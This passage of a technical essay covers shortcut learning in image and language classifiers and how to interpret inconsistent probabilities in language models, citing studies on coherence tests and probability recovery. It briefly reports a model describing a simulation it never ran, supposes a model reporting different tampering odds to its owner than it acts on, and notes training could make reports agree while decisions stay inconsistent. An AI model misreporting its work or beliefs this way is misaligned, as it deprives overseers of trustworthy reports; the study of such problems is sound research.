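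The networks lost about half of their predictive performance when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The style of the "left" and "right" markers differed between the sources, so in one test the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive X-ray and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied its odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size generally had much less effect. This was only one pair of X-rays, but the edit shows directly that the markers affected the output.

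The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the researchers worked, announced that the networks had ignored clinically significant signs. The paper's account is more cautious: maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, and an image generator trained to make negative X-rays look positive altered the lungs as well as the markers. The networks therefore had access to genuine signs of disease and may have used them to some extent.

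Testing at a new hospital misses some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a shortcut based on either could still work there. Zech and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a network trained to detect collapsed lungs might instead learn to detect the chest tubes doctors use to treat them. It could perform well at almost any hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

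Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A clean result covers only the shortcuts that researchers tested for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that collecting more data instead does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning.

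### Words that give away the answer

Shortcuts also arise when people write examples for a dataset. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. To build two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

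Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% of the time on MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common answer on SNLI would have scored 34%. Workers had often used words like "nobody" or "never" to write false hypotheses, added a purpose or cause to write possible ones, and replaced specific words like "dog" with general ones like "animal" to write true ones.

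Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into those this classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on these clues, which is probably true, but the gap doesn't prove that the systems rely on them too much. Whenever a premise leaves some doubt, the wording of the hypothesis is good evidence about the answer in this dataset. An ideal predictor would use that evidence, so it would also do worse on questions chosen because their wording suggests the wrong answer.

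Gururangan and colleagues write that the clues don't make any of the workers' examples incorrect. The problem is the skewed mix of examples, and deleting the easy ones can skew it differently. If someone removes every false hypothesis containing "no", then "no" becomes a sign that a hypothesis is true or possible.

They found that in SNLI, 8.8% of the true hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If true, false and undetermined hypotheses are equally common, a hypothesis like this is true about 96% of the time. A system that relied on shared words would conclude that if the dog chased the cat, the cat chased the dog. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen examined heuristics of this kind in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019).

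*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also guess the answers from hypotheses alone when language models wrote them instead of the workers. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on hypotheses from other language models than on those written by people, so the models' writing may share patterns that people's writing lacks.

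*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples that are easy for a hypothesis-only model. This raised accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 percentage points. But the usual clues still help predict the answers to SNLI's test questions, so this gain is weak evidence that the system stopped relying on them.

Selecting from accurate data can also easily create a shortcut. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers kept only restaurant reviews that were positive and mentioned the ambiance, or were negative and didn't. Every label could be correct, yet a model trained on this dataset learns to predict a positive review whenever "ambiance" appears. As with the COVID-19 X-rays, the data can't distinguish this rule from judging the review's sentiment, because the researchers removed every review for which the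 two rules would give different predictions.

### Why training favours some features

When several features predict the answer, a network doesn't always use the most predictive one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

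They created artificial data with two features and chose the predictivity and availability of each. The "core" feature indicated the right answer 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" feature was no more reliable but had a stronger presence in the input. Because the two were correlated, even an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent. They therefore measured

shortcut bias = (network's reliance on the shortcut) − (ideal classifier's reliance on the shortcut),

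where reliance runs from −1, for decisions that follow only the core feature, to 1, for decisions that follow only the shortcut. A network that simply reads its dataset correctly has a bias of zero.

When a shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive. One network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased, while linear models were relatively unbiased. These networks were wrong about their own dataset, so the ideal posterior for that dataset would have predicted their behaviour incorrectly.

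Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for when this should happen. They proved that a simplified network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's strength in the input and μ measures how far apart it places the two classes. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04, so the network should be more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as strong as the core feature. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias, though, and the difference in sensitivity could be tiny.

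The same thing happens with pictures. Hermann and colleagues represented the two features by the colours of a circle and a square, and found that an image classifier favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match, such as a duck on a lake. The classifier depended on the background much more than an ideal classifier would. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour each made the classifier better at recognising birds on the wrong background.

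Availability can be hard to measure. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises as a shortcut becomes more predictive, so availability and predictiveness are hard to separate in a trained network. On Waterbirds, the measure can also miss a second shortcut that the network learns after the first.

The strongest or earliest feature in a network may not be the one that best explains the answers, even in the training data. If several networks all tend to rely on backgrounds rather than birds, their variables could also agree with each other without matching the variables in the world.

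### Features a network has but doesn't rely on

A network that uses a shortcut may also have learned the intended feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images. They tested each classifier on normal images and on images with a plain grey background. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

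| Background matched in training | Worst group, normal images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The classifier that was never shown a bird on the wrong background could recognise birds very well, but did so much less often when the background was misleading. All of these classifiers had first trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, so they might have learned about birds from those.

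To test classifiers without that advantage, Kirichenko and colleagues put a simple image above a harder one, such as a handwritten 0 or 1 above a coat or a dress. During training, the digit always matched the clothing, and the classifier learned to rely entirely on the digit. When the two conflicted, its accuracy was 0%. Yet a linear classifier trained on features from its last internal layer, using examples where the digit did not predict the clothing, identified the clothing with high accuracy. The linear classifier was less accurate when the harder images were cars and trucks, unless at least 1% of the original classifier's training images had broken the pattern.

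By the definition used here, the clothing variable was not the network's belief about what it was classifying, because the network didn't act on that variable. A researcher who found the variable with a probe and expected the network to answer "coat" would have been wrong whenever the digit indicated "dress".

Kirichenko and colleagues used this observation to develop a remedy. They kept a network's internal features and retrained only the last layer, using a small set of examples in which each combination of answer and shortcut was equally common. The next table compares accuracy before and after retraining, with averages weighted by how common each group was in the training data.

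| Task and shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type from background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour from gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Language inference from negation | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments from groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst groups in all four tasks but lowered average accuracy in all four. Although the networks had modeled their training data better with the shortcuts, retraining brought them closer to what the researchers wanted.

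The Waterbirds figures suggest that relying on the background may even have been reasonable. Suppose a network recognises the bird correctly 94% of the time and knows that the background matches 95% of the time. If the two conflict and it has no further information, the background is right with probability

(0.95 × 0.06) / (0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.94) ≈ 0.55.

A perfect observer of birds would ignore the background, but this network should give it a little weight. Hermann and colleagues compared networks with an ideal classifier that works directly with the features, whereas a network has to extract them from pixels. Some of the bias they measured could therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty about the bird.

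Retraining on balanced examples doesn't guarantee correct probabilities either. In the two-hospital example, retraining the last layer on equal numbers of each combination of hospital and disease would remove its reliance on the scanner, but would also fit it to a population in which half the patients are ill. The network would then give a scan with the sign a 0.8 probability of disease, which is further from the correct 0.17 at hospital C than the original 0.73. Its output would still have to be adjusted for how common the disease is at hospital C.

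How much retraining the last layer can fix also depends on the task. Image classifiers often rely on texture where people would rely on shape. When shape and texture conflicted, one network classified 21% of images by shape. Retraining its last layer on images with misleading textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical images, retraining the last layer could improve results for the group the network classified worst, but the network remained susceptible to shortcuts.

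### Shortcuts in recent language models

A language model that has learned a shortcut can be confidently wrong. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of misleading correlations and tested common methods for detecting language models' false statements, including those based on confidence, consistency and internal probes. It argues that such correlations undermine detection. We should expect this if the model believes the false statement. At hospital C, the two-hospital network would output 0.73 however many times we ran it, and its internal variables would agree with that output.

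*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that learned shortcuts through reinforcement learning, associating irrelevant cues with particular tools. For example, an agent might learn to search the web whenever a question contains a date, if searching had usually led to reward on such questions. A researcher who saw a variable become active before each search might name it "needs more information", when "contains a date" would better predict the agent's next action. To distinguish the two, she would need some questions that contain a date but that the agent can answer without searching, and others that contain no date but that it can't answer without searching.

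Researchers have begun to automate the search for such cases. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns that recur in a text classifier's training data but aren't logically necessary for its task. Each proposal includes short code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. A second language model then edits texts to test whether the pattern affects the classifier. The method can only test patterns proposed by the first model, which must also judge what the task requires. It would be harder to apply to a variable like the hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. The network could recognise the hospital from most parts of the image, but people looking at the same image might have no name for the features it used.

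## What an inconsistent predictor can be said to believe

The network that relied on the scanner gave the wrong probability of disease at hospital C, 0.73, but this was a single number that a researcher could look for. Suppose a model uses a probability of 0.7 for "it rained" in one computation and 0.5 for "it did not rain" in another. No probability distribution assigns both, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one. A researcher could read both numbers correctly and still not know what to say the model believes.

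Any reasoner with limited time will be inconsistent somewhere, because the standard rules of probability require more than it can compute. Better training therefore can't remove all of a predictor's inconsistencies.

### Logical omniscience

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we can learn it only by observation, but if the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we could find the answer just by thinking for longer.

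Probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well, but not uncertainty about the digit. Suppose the digit is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that the digit is 7, because every true statement implies every mathematical truth. A claim can't be less probable than something that implies it, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is 7. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and no limited reasoner meets it.

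The usual argument for coherence has the same problem. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. But a bookmaker who knows the digit can make a Dutch book against anybody who doesn't, by betting on the digit.

### What counts as a belief for a limited reasoner

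Ian Hacking's 1967 remedy, as Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, was to apply the rule about implication only after someone has proved the implication. A belief is then a probability relative to what the reasoner has proved so far, and any inconsistency is acceptable until the reasoner can prove it is one. This allows ignorance about π, but it does not allow probabilities of 0.7 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation, at least for a reasoner that can recognise a negation. It also does not specify what probability to give a claim while its connections to other claims are only suspected.

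In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed requiring coherence only within the limited set of sentences that a reasoner is considering. A belief then belongs to one such set, and probabilities from different sets can disagree. The model could give rain a probability of 0.7 in one set and 0.5 in another, much as the witness's beliefs depended on whether she was looking at a line-up or helping an artist.

Garrabrant and colleagues judge a reasoner by how its beliefs develop. They imagine a market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner has to buy and sell shares at a price equal to the probability it assigns to the sentence. Each day, a slow process of deduction proves more theorems, and traders bet using strategies they can compute reasonably quickly. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. For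 example, if "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and, once deduction had proved the sentence, gain 50 cents on each. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

Each day, the logical inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct assigns probabilities to a finite list of sentences. These probabilities are its beliefs at that moment, and they don't include what it could work out with more time. They become fully coherent only in the limit, but the inductor learns many logical patterns much sooner. For example, if a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor's probabilities for the three outputs will eventually add up to about one, even for inputs on which it hasn't had time to run the program.

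On any particular day, however, a logical inductor can be inconsistent in almost any way. Someone could set all its probabilities to zero on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from one bad day. Early on, it might give a sentence a probability of 0.01 and the conjunction of that sentence with another 0.12, which implies a conditional probability of 1,200%. A trained network whose weights no longer change is more like one day of this process than the whole process, so we can't use the criterion to tell whether the network's present beliefs are reasonable.

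*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a belief differently, as a best guess given a particular set of arguments. The guess treats quantities as independent unless an argument connects them. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so this method predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of consecutive primes up to N, where consecutive means differing by 1, and assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair, and the estimate changes once this argument is included. A probability of 1 can therefore be wrong here, because it doesn't account for the chance that a new argument will overturn it.

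The same thing happens in a small circuit with three random input bits. The output is 1 if exactly one of two intermediate values is 1, and each is estimated to have a 3/8 chance of being 1. Treating them as independent gives 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 0.47. The true probability is 0.25 because the two values share an input, but 0.47 is a reasonable estimate for someone who hasn't noticed that.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu allow mistakes like these, but they want the guesses that follow from any one set of arguments to add up properly. The 0.7 and 0.5 would break this rule if both came from the same arguments. They would be acceptable if the model took the wet street into account when it gave the 0.7, and the 0.5 was a default from before it had considered anything. This seems the most useful of the four ideas for interpretability, since a researcher who applies it has to find out which considerations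 went into each number. But it is incomplete. Christiano, Neyman and Xu know of no estimator with all six properties they want, and their best attempt often produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continues the search for estimates that would appear reasonable given the particular arguments supplied.

### Repairing the numbers

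Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "it rained" and 0.5 to "it did not rain". A researcher who wants a coherent answer can adjust these probabilities so that they sum to 1. The least-squares adjustment, which makes the smallest total squared change, gives rain (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.60. Dividing both numbers by their sum gives rain 0.7/1.2 ≈ 0.583. She could also treat the 0.5 for "it did not rain" as a second opinion of 0.5 for rain and average the log odds of the two opinions. The average of 0.847 and 0 is 0.424, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.604.

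These answers are close enough that the choice hardly matters, but it can matter with three linked claims. Suppose a camera in the diamond vault goes dark, and the cause must be a power fault, scheduled maintenance or tampering. The model gives these causes probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.5. The log-odds method shifts every log odds by the same amount, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. With two claims, this is the same as averaging.

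| Cause | Model | Least squares | Rescaling | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power fault | 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.733 |
| Maintenance | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.234 |
| Tampering | 0.1 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.033 |

Least squares would normally subtract the same amount from each number, but that would make the probability of tampering negative, so it sets that probability to zero and subtracts 0.2 from each of the others. If sending a guard costs one unit and missing a case of tampering costs 20, the owner should send a guard whenever the probability of tampering is above 0.05. She would do so only if she rescaled the numbers. The error from least squares would also persist, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

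The result also depends on which questions the researcher asks. If she asks about rain in two wordings and gets 0.7 both times, least squares gives (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.63 instead of 0.60, although she has learned nothing new about the weather. One property Christiano, Neyman and Xu want is that repeating an argument should change nothing. They would combine the arguments behind the numbers, and if the 0.5 was only a default, the combined answer would be 0.7.

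### A belief the model never acts on

Suppose the model buys a ticket whenever the price is below the model's probability of winning. One ticket costs 0.65 and pays one unit if it rained. Another costs 0.45 and pays one unit if it did not. A least-squares repair gives probabilities of 0.60 for rain and 0.40 for no rain, so a researcher would predict that the model refuses both tickets. The other two repairs give the same prediction.

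The model buys both tickets because it uses 0.7 for one decision and 0.5 for the other. It pays 1.10 for a pair that is certain to return 1. The repaired belief is wrong about both purchases, and it may not correspond to anything in the model.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to measure a model's inconsistency by the guaranteed profit, per unit of total stake, from the best Dutch book someone could make against it. If the model trades at its own probabilities, it will pay 1.20 for a pair of tickets that together return 1. It is certain to lose 0.20 on two units of stake, so the measure is 0.10. This measure also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one probability. Here, 0.7 moves to 0.6 and 0.5 moves to 0.4.

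### What to report

The simplest policy is to report the repaired distribution. The vault's owner can use it to decide whether to send a guard, whereas she can't calculate expected costs sensibly from probabilities that add up to 1.5. But the repaired distribution depends on the researcher's choice of method as well as on the model, and it can hide inconsistencies that she should investigate. For example, the model might give tampering a probability of 0.1 when it controls the doors and 0.01 when it writes to her. Averaging the two numbers would hide the difference, which could mean that the model is misleading her or just that it uses different computations for the two tasks.

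A researcher could instead report each commitment together with the context in which the model uses it. This would have predicted both ticket purchases and shown the owner that the model's messages don't match its control of the doors. It is also much harder, because the researcher has to identify the contexts, and a new situation may not clearly belong to any of them. The owner may also end up with several answers and no guidance on which to trust. Still, the local commitments are the best record to keep, because researchers can use them to calculate a repair or a measure of conflict later, but can't recover them from a repaired average.

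The remaining policy is to report the conflict itself. Even without knowing whether it rained, researchers can tell from a conflict that at least one of the numbers is wrong or that they have misread the model. A system that warned of conflicts could hand those decisions to a person. But it would miss the error in the wet-street model, whose mistaken 0.96 was coherent, and it might also warn too often. Andrews suggests giving a language model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

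Even within a role, some conflicts are too hard for a limited reasoner to find. Following the market criterion, we can reasonably ignore conflicts that only a trader with far more computing power could exploit. The size of a conflict is also a poor guide to its importance. In the camera example, the best Dutch book earns 0.20 per unit of stake using only bets on the power fault and maintenance. Changing the model's probability of tampering from 0.1 to 0.01 would matter a great deal to the owner but leave this measure unchanged.

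### Can a mix of heuristics reduce to human physics?

A predictor might also model the physical world in inconsistent ways, which is a problem for a proposal to translate predictors by brute force. Given unlimited computing power, researchers would write down the physics that people use, then look for a proof that the predictor's model reduces to it under normal conditions. Physicists do something similar, which philosophers call intertheoretic reduction, when they show that general relativity gives Newton's laws for slow objects in weak gravity. The proof would show which of the predictor's variables correspond to the diamond and the pedestal, so researchers would not have to train a reporter without knowing whether it would work.

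One argument for the proposal is that the match ought to be unique, because human physics would not be grounded in anything if several matches were equally good. That seems too strong, since two matches could agree on everything people have ever checked and still differ on a convincing fake.

The predictor might also mix detailed and coarse variables, use several models of physics at once, or rely on heuristics instead of laws. The proposal mentions these obstacles but leaves open how serious they are. If the predictor's commitments contradict each other, a single proof that starts from all of them is worthless, because a contradiction implies every statement. The proof could reduce the predictor to human physics, but it could equally well reduce it to any rival theory.

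Researchers would have to reduce each heuristic separately, under the conditions in which the predictor uses it. Suppose the predictor can infer that the diamond is present either from the weight on the pedestal or from the way the stone reflects light. Under normal conditions, both heuristics correspond to "the diamond is there", so a mix of heuristics doesn't necessarily prevent a reduction. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy of the same weight, the weight heuristic implies that the diamond is present, while the light heuristic implies that it is gone. A proof about normal conditions can't determine which answer to attribute to the predictor. The researchers would have to find out which heuristic controls its forecast.

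Unlimited computing power also brings back the problem of logical omniscience. A search for proofs could derive consequences of the predictor's heuristics that the predictor never computed, and researchers might then report them as things it knows. By the standard that Christiano, Cotra and Xu set for their reporter, the predictor doesn't know these consequences, because they played no part in its predictions.

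In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski proposes a translation that doesn't need the predictor to be consistent. An observer builds a large probabilistic model that includes the world, the questions people ask and the predictor's whole computation. The translation of the predictor's state is the probability this model gives to "the diamond is there", given that computation. The predictor's heuristics can contradict each other because the observer treats them as evidence, like the testimony of witnesses who disagree.

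But the result may be closer to what the observer should believe than to what the predictor believes. For the wet-street model, an observer who knew about the sprinklers would report 0.46, while the model acts on 0.96. Demski sees a related problem with logical knowledge. The observer needs enough of it to interpret the predictor, but not so much that the translation includes conclusions the predictor hasn't reached. Demski doesn't know how to specify the right amount.

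## Measured inconsistency in language models and attempts to repair it

A model that gives "it rained" a probability of 0.7 and "it did not rain" 0.5 might hold one coherent probability and report it badly, in which case researchers could hope to recover it. Or it might hold no such probability. Then asking in a better way would not help, and any consistent number a method returned would be an artifact of the method.

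Researchers test for inconsistency with identities that all probabilities must obey. Two common ones are

P(A) + P(not A) = 1,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

The second holds because each side counts a case twice when A and B both happen. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow, 0.5 to wind, 0.2 to both and 0.8 to at least one. The left side is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, so at least one of the four probabilities is wrong, regardless of tomorrow's weather.

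Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths ran tests like these on GPT-4 in 2024. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4's answers broke the identities in systematic ways that resembled people's errors. Its answers to a repeated question also varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale, as people's do. Unbiased random variation can't explain the systematic errors, because its effect on the identities would average out over repeated answers. But Ku and colleagues warn that a failure may reflect how researchers phrase or score a question rather than a missing ability.

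### How often the answers conflict

Freedman and Toni (2025) created a larger test in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. They used GPT-4o to generate 517 uncertain claims, mostly about science and history, each with a negation, a more specific version and a more general version. They tested six other models from 2024 or earlier on 400 of these claims, and GPT-4o on 100.

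On average, the models gave a claim and its negation probabilities whose sum was off from 100% by more than 5 percentage points in 86% of cases, and by more than 15 points in 64%. These shares were 82% and 46% for GPT-4o, and about 97% and 91% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference on average.

The models gave the more specific claim a lower probability than the original only 58% of the time, and gave the more general claim a higher probability 72% of the time. These figures probably overstate the problem, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures and language models often answer in round numbers.

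Random variation around coherent probabilities explains little of the models' inconsistency. To reduce this variation, Freedman and Toni averaged five answers to each question. For the two GPT models, they also averaged the five numbers the model was most likely to write, weighted by their probabilities. For GPT-4o, this reduced the share of misses above 5 points from 82% to 75%, but raised the share above 15 points from 46% to 52%.

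In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models, two of them newer, on forecasting questions. They used ten pairs of opposite events, ten pairs of rewordings and ten series of six thresholds. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers were inconsistent in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

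When all the related questions were asked in the same chat, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Qwen 2.5 32B, the oldest of the three, also improved markedly. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a common representation that persists across chats.

Their rates for separate chats include any violation, however small, so they are hard to compare with Freedman and Toni's. Some of their pairs are also not exact opposites. For example, Elon Musk could resign from Tesla without being removed, so the probabilities that he will "be removed" as chief executive and that he will "still be" chief executive can properly add up to less than one.

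The improvement within a chat is weak evidence that the models have coherent beliefs. A model with its earlier answer of 0.35 in context can get 0.65 by subtracting it from 1, even if the 0.35 was arbitrary.

Another of Filbry and colleagues' experiments shows that a model's probabilities can be coherent but wrong. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify an invented protein from measurements, in a case that required a computer simulation. Without a way to run code, Gemini described a simulation it could not have carried out and reported the results. Its probabilities for the four candidates added up to one, but it gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run code, it gave that protein 27%.

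### One network, two opposite errors

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured the size of the violations in Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. Each of the 160 test items was a pair of sentences or passages from medical research, with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

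Qwen's probabilities were measured in two ways. One was to take the probabilities the network gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and the other was to ask it to write the probabilities down. The table covers 480 statements, each paired with its negation.

| | Jev | Qwen, next word | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of the sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
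| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

The same Qwen network tended to reject both statements under one method and accept both under the other. This is good evidence that some of the inconsistency comes from how researchers obtain the probabilities, not from what the network believes.

The simplest version of that explanation still fails. If a model had one probability for each event and distorted it in a fixed way when reporting it, it would give the same answer for "the label is not X" and "the label is Y or Z", which describe the same event. Jev's answers to the two differed by 0.060 on average, about five times the difference when it was asked an identical question twice. Qwen's next-word probabilities differed by 0.106.

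Jev's averages suggest that the wording itself affects its answers. Since exactly one of three labels applies, a coherent model's answers must average 1/3 for "is X" and 2/3 for both "is not X" and "is Y or Z". Jev averaged 0.38 for "is X" and 0.62 for "is Y or Z", as if coherent beliefs had been shifted towards one half. But the same shift should have lowered "is not X" to 0.62 as well, and Jev averaged 0.67. Researchers looking for a coherent belief behind these answers would therefore have to explain the effect of each wording separately.

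Whether stronger models do better depends on the test. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for opposite events added up to almost exactly one. They ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off, so it might have done better with more computation. None of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026.

### A single test for every inconsistency

A model can pass every negation check and still be inconsistent. If it gave each of the three labels a probability of 0.38 and each negation 0.62, every label and its negation would add up to 1, but the three labels together would add up to 1.14.

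The measure that Andrews proposes, the best guaranteed profit from betting against the model, catches any inconsistency among a set of answers. To calculate it, a researcher first lists every state of the world that the questions distinguish. A bettor then chooses a stake bᵢ on each event Eᵢ, positive to buy a ticket at the model's price pᵢ and negative to sell one. The bettor's profit in state ω is

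Π(ω) = Σ bᵢ [1(Eᵢ, ω) − pᵢ],

where 1(Eᵢ, ω) is 1 if the event happens in that state and 0 otherwise. A linear program, a standard method of optimisation, finds the stakes that make the lowest profit in any state as high as possible, while keeping the total size of the stakes at or below one.

In the three-label example, the bettor sells the model a third of a ticket on each label, for 0.38 in total. The bettor pays back 1/3 whichever label applies, and so is certain to gain about 0.047. If the best guaranteed profit is zero, de Finetti's theorem implies that the answers are coherent, so no other test of the same answers could find an inconsistency.

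The calculation becomes impractical for large sets of unrelated questions, since 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers. As Li and colleagues point out, a model could also get a perfect score with useless answers by always giving a probability of 1/3 to a single label and 2/3 to its negation.

Andrews suggests using the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. He also cites a 2025 study in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts reduced its inconsistencies, even though consistency was not part of the reward. Either kind of training could make a model's beliefs more coherent. But a penalty on stated probabilities could also teach the model to make its reports agree while leaving the computations behind its decisions as inconsistent as before.

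### Extracting coherent probabilities from activations

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for coherent probabilities inside the network. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, 1,728 questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die. Each question had an opposite, here the probability of rolling any number other than 5. For every question, they recorded the last layer's activations at the final token (a word or part of a word).

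They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to compress the activations into ten numbers, z₁ to z₁₀. In alternating stages of training, they reversed the sign of z₁, left the other nine numbers alone, and trained the autoencoder to produce the activations for the opposite question. This pushes z₁ to encode whatever changes in the activations when a question becomes its opposite.

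Apart from a scaling factor, they interpret z₁ as log odds and convert it to a probability:

P = exp(z₁) / [1 + exp(z₁)].

If z₁ is 1.1 for one question and −1.1 for its opposite, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The autoencoder processes the two questions separately, so their values need not be exact opposites, but its training favours values that are close to it. It never receives the true probabilities or the ones Gemma states.

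The table gives results for 480 new questions and their opposites, about combinations of dice that were not in the training data.

| Source of the probability | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Correlation with the truth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's stated answer | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated answers, divided by the pair's sum | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
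| Recovered without the sign reversal | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on the truth | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate on these questions, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model has a hidden ability to make more accurate judgements. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method reduced the average distance from 0.24 to 0.07, while the mean squared error rose from 0.097 to 0.113.

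Dividing each pair of stated answers by its sum made them at least as coherent as the recovered answers, and doing this requires no access to the network. The linear probe is a poor comparison because it had roughly one coefficient per training example. It fitted the training examples almost perfectly but failed on the new ones.

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder without the sign-reversal constraint and picked the number that differed most consistently between opposite questions. That number correlated with the truth almost as well as the constrained version did, but was less coherent than Gemma's stated answers. The activations evidently contain information about how likely an event is, but most of the coherence seems to come from the constraint.

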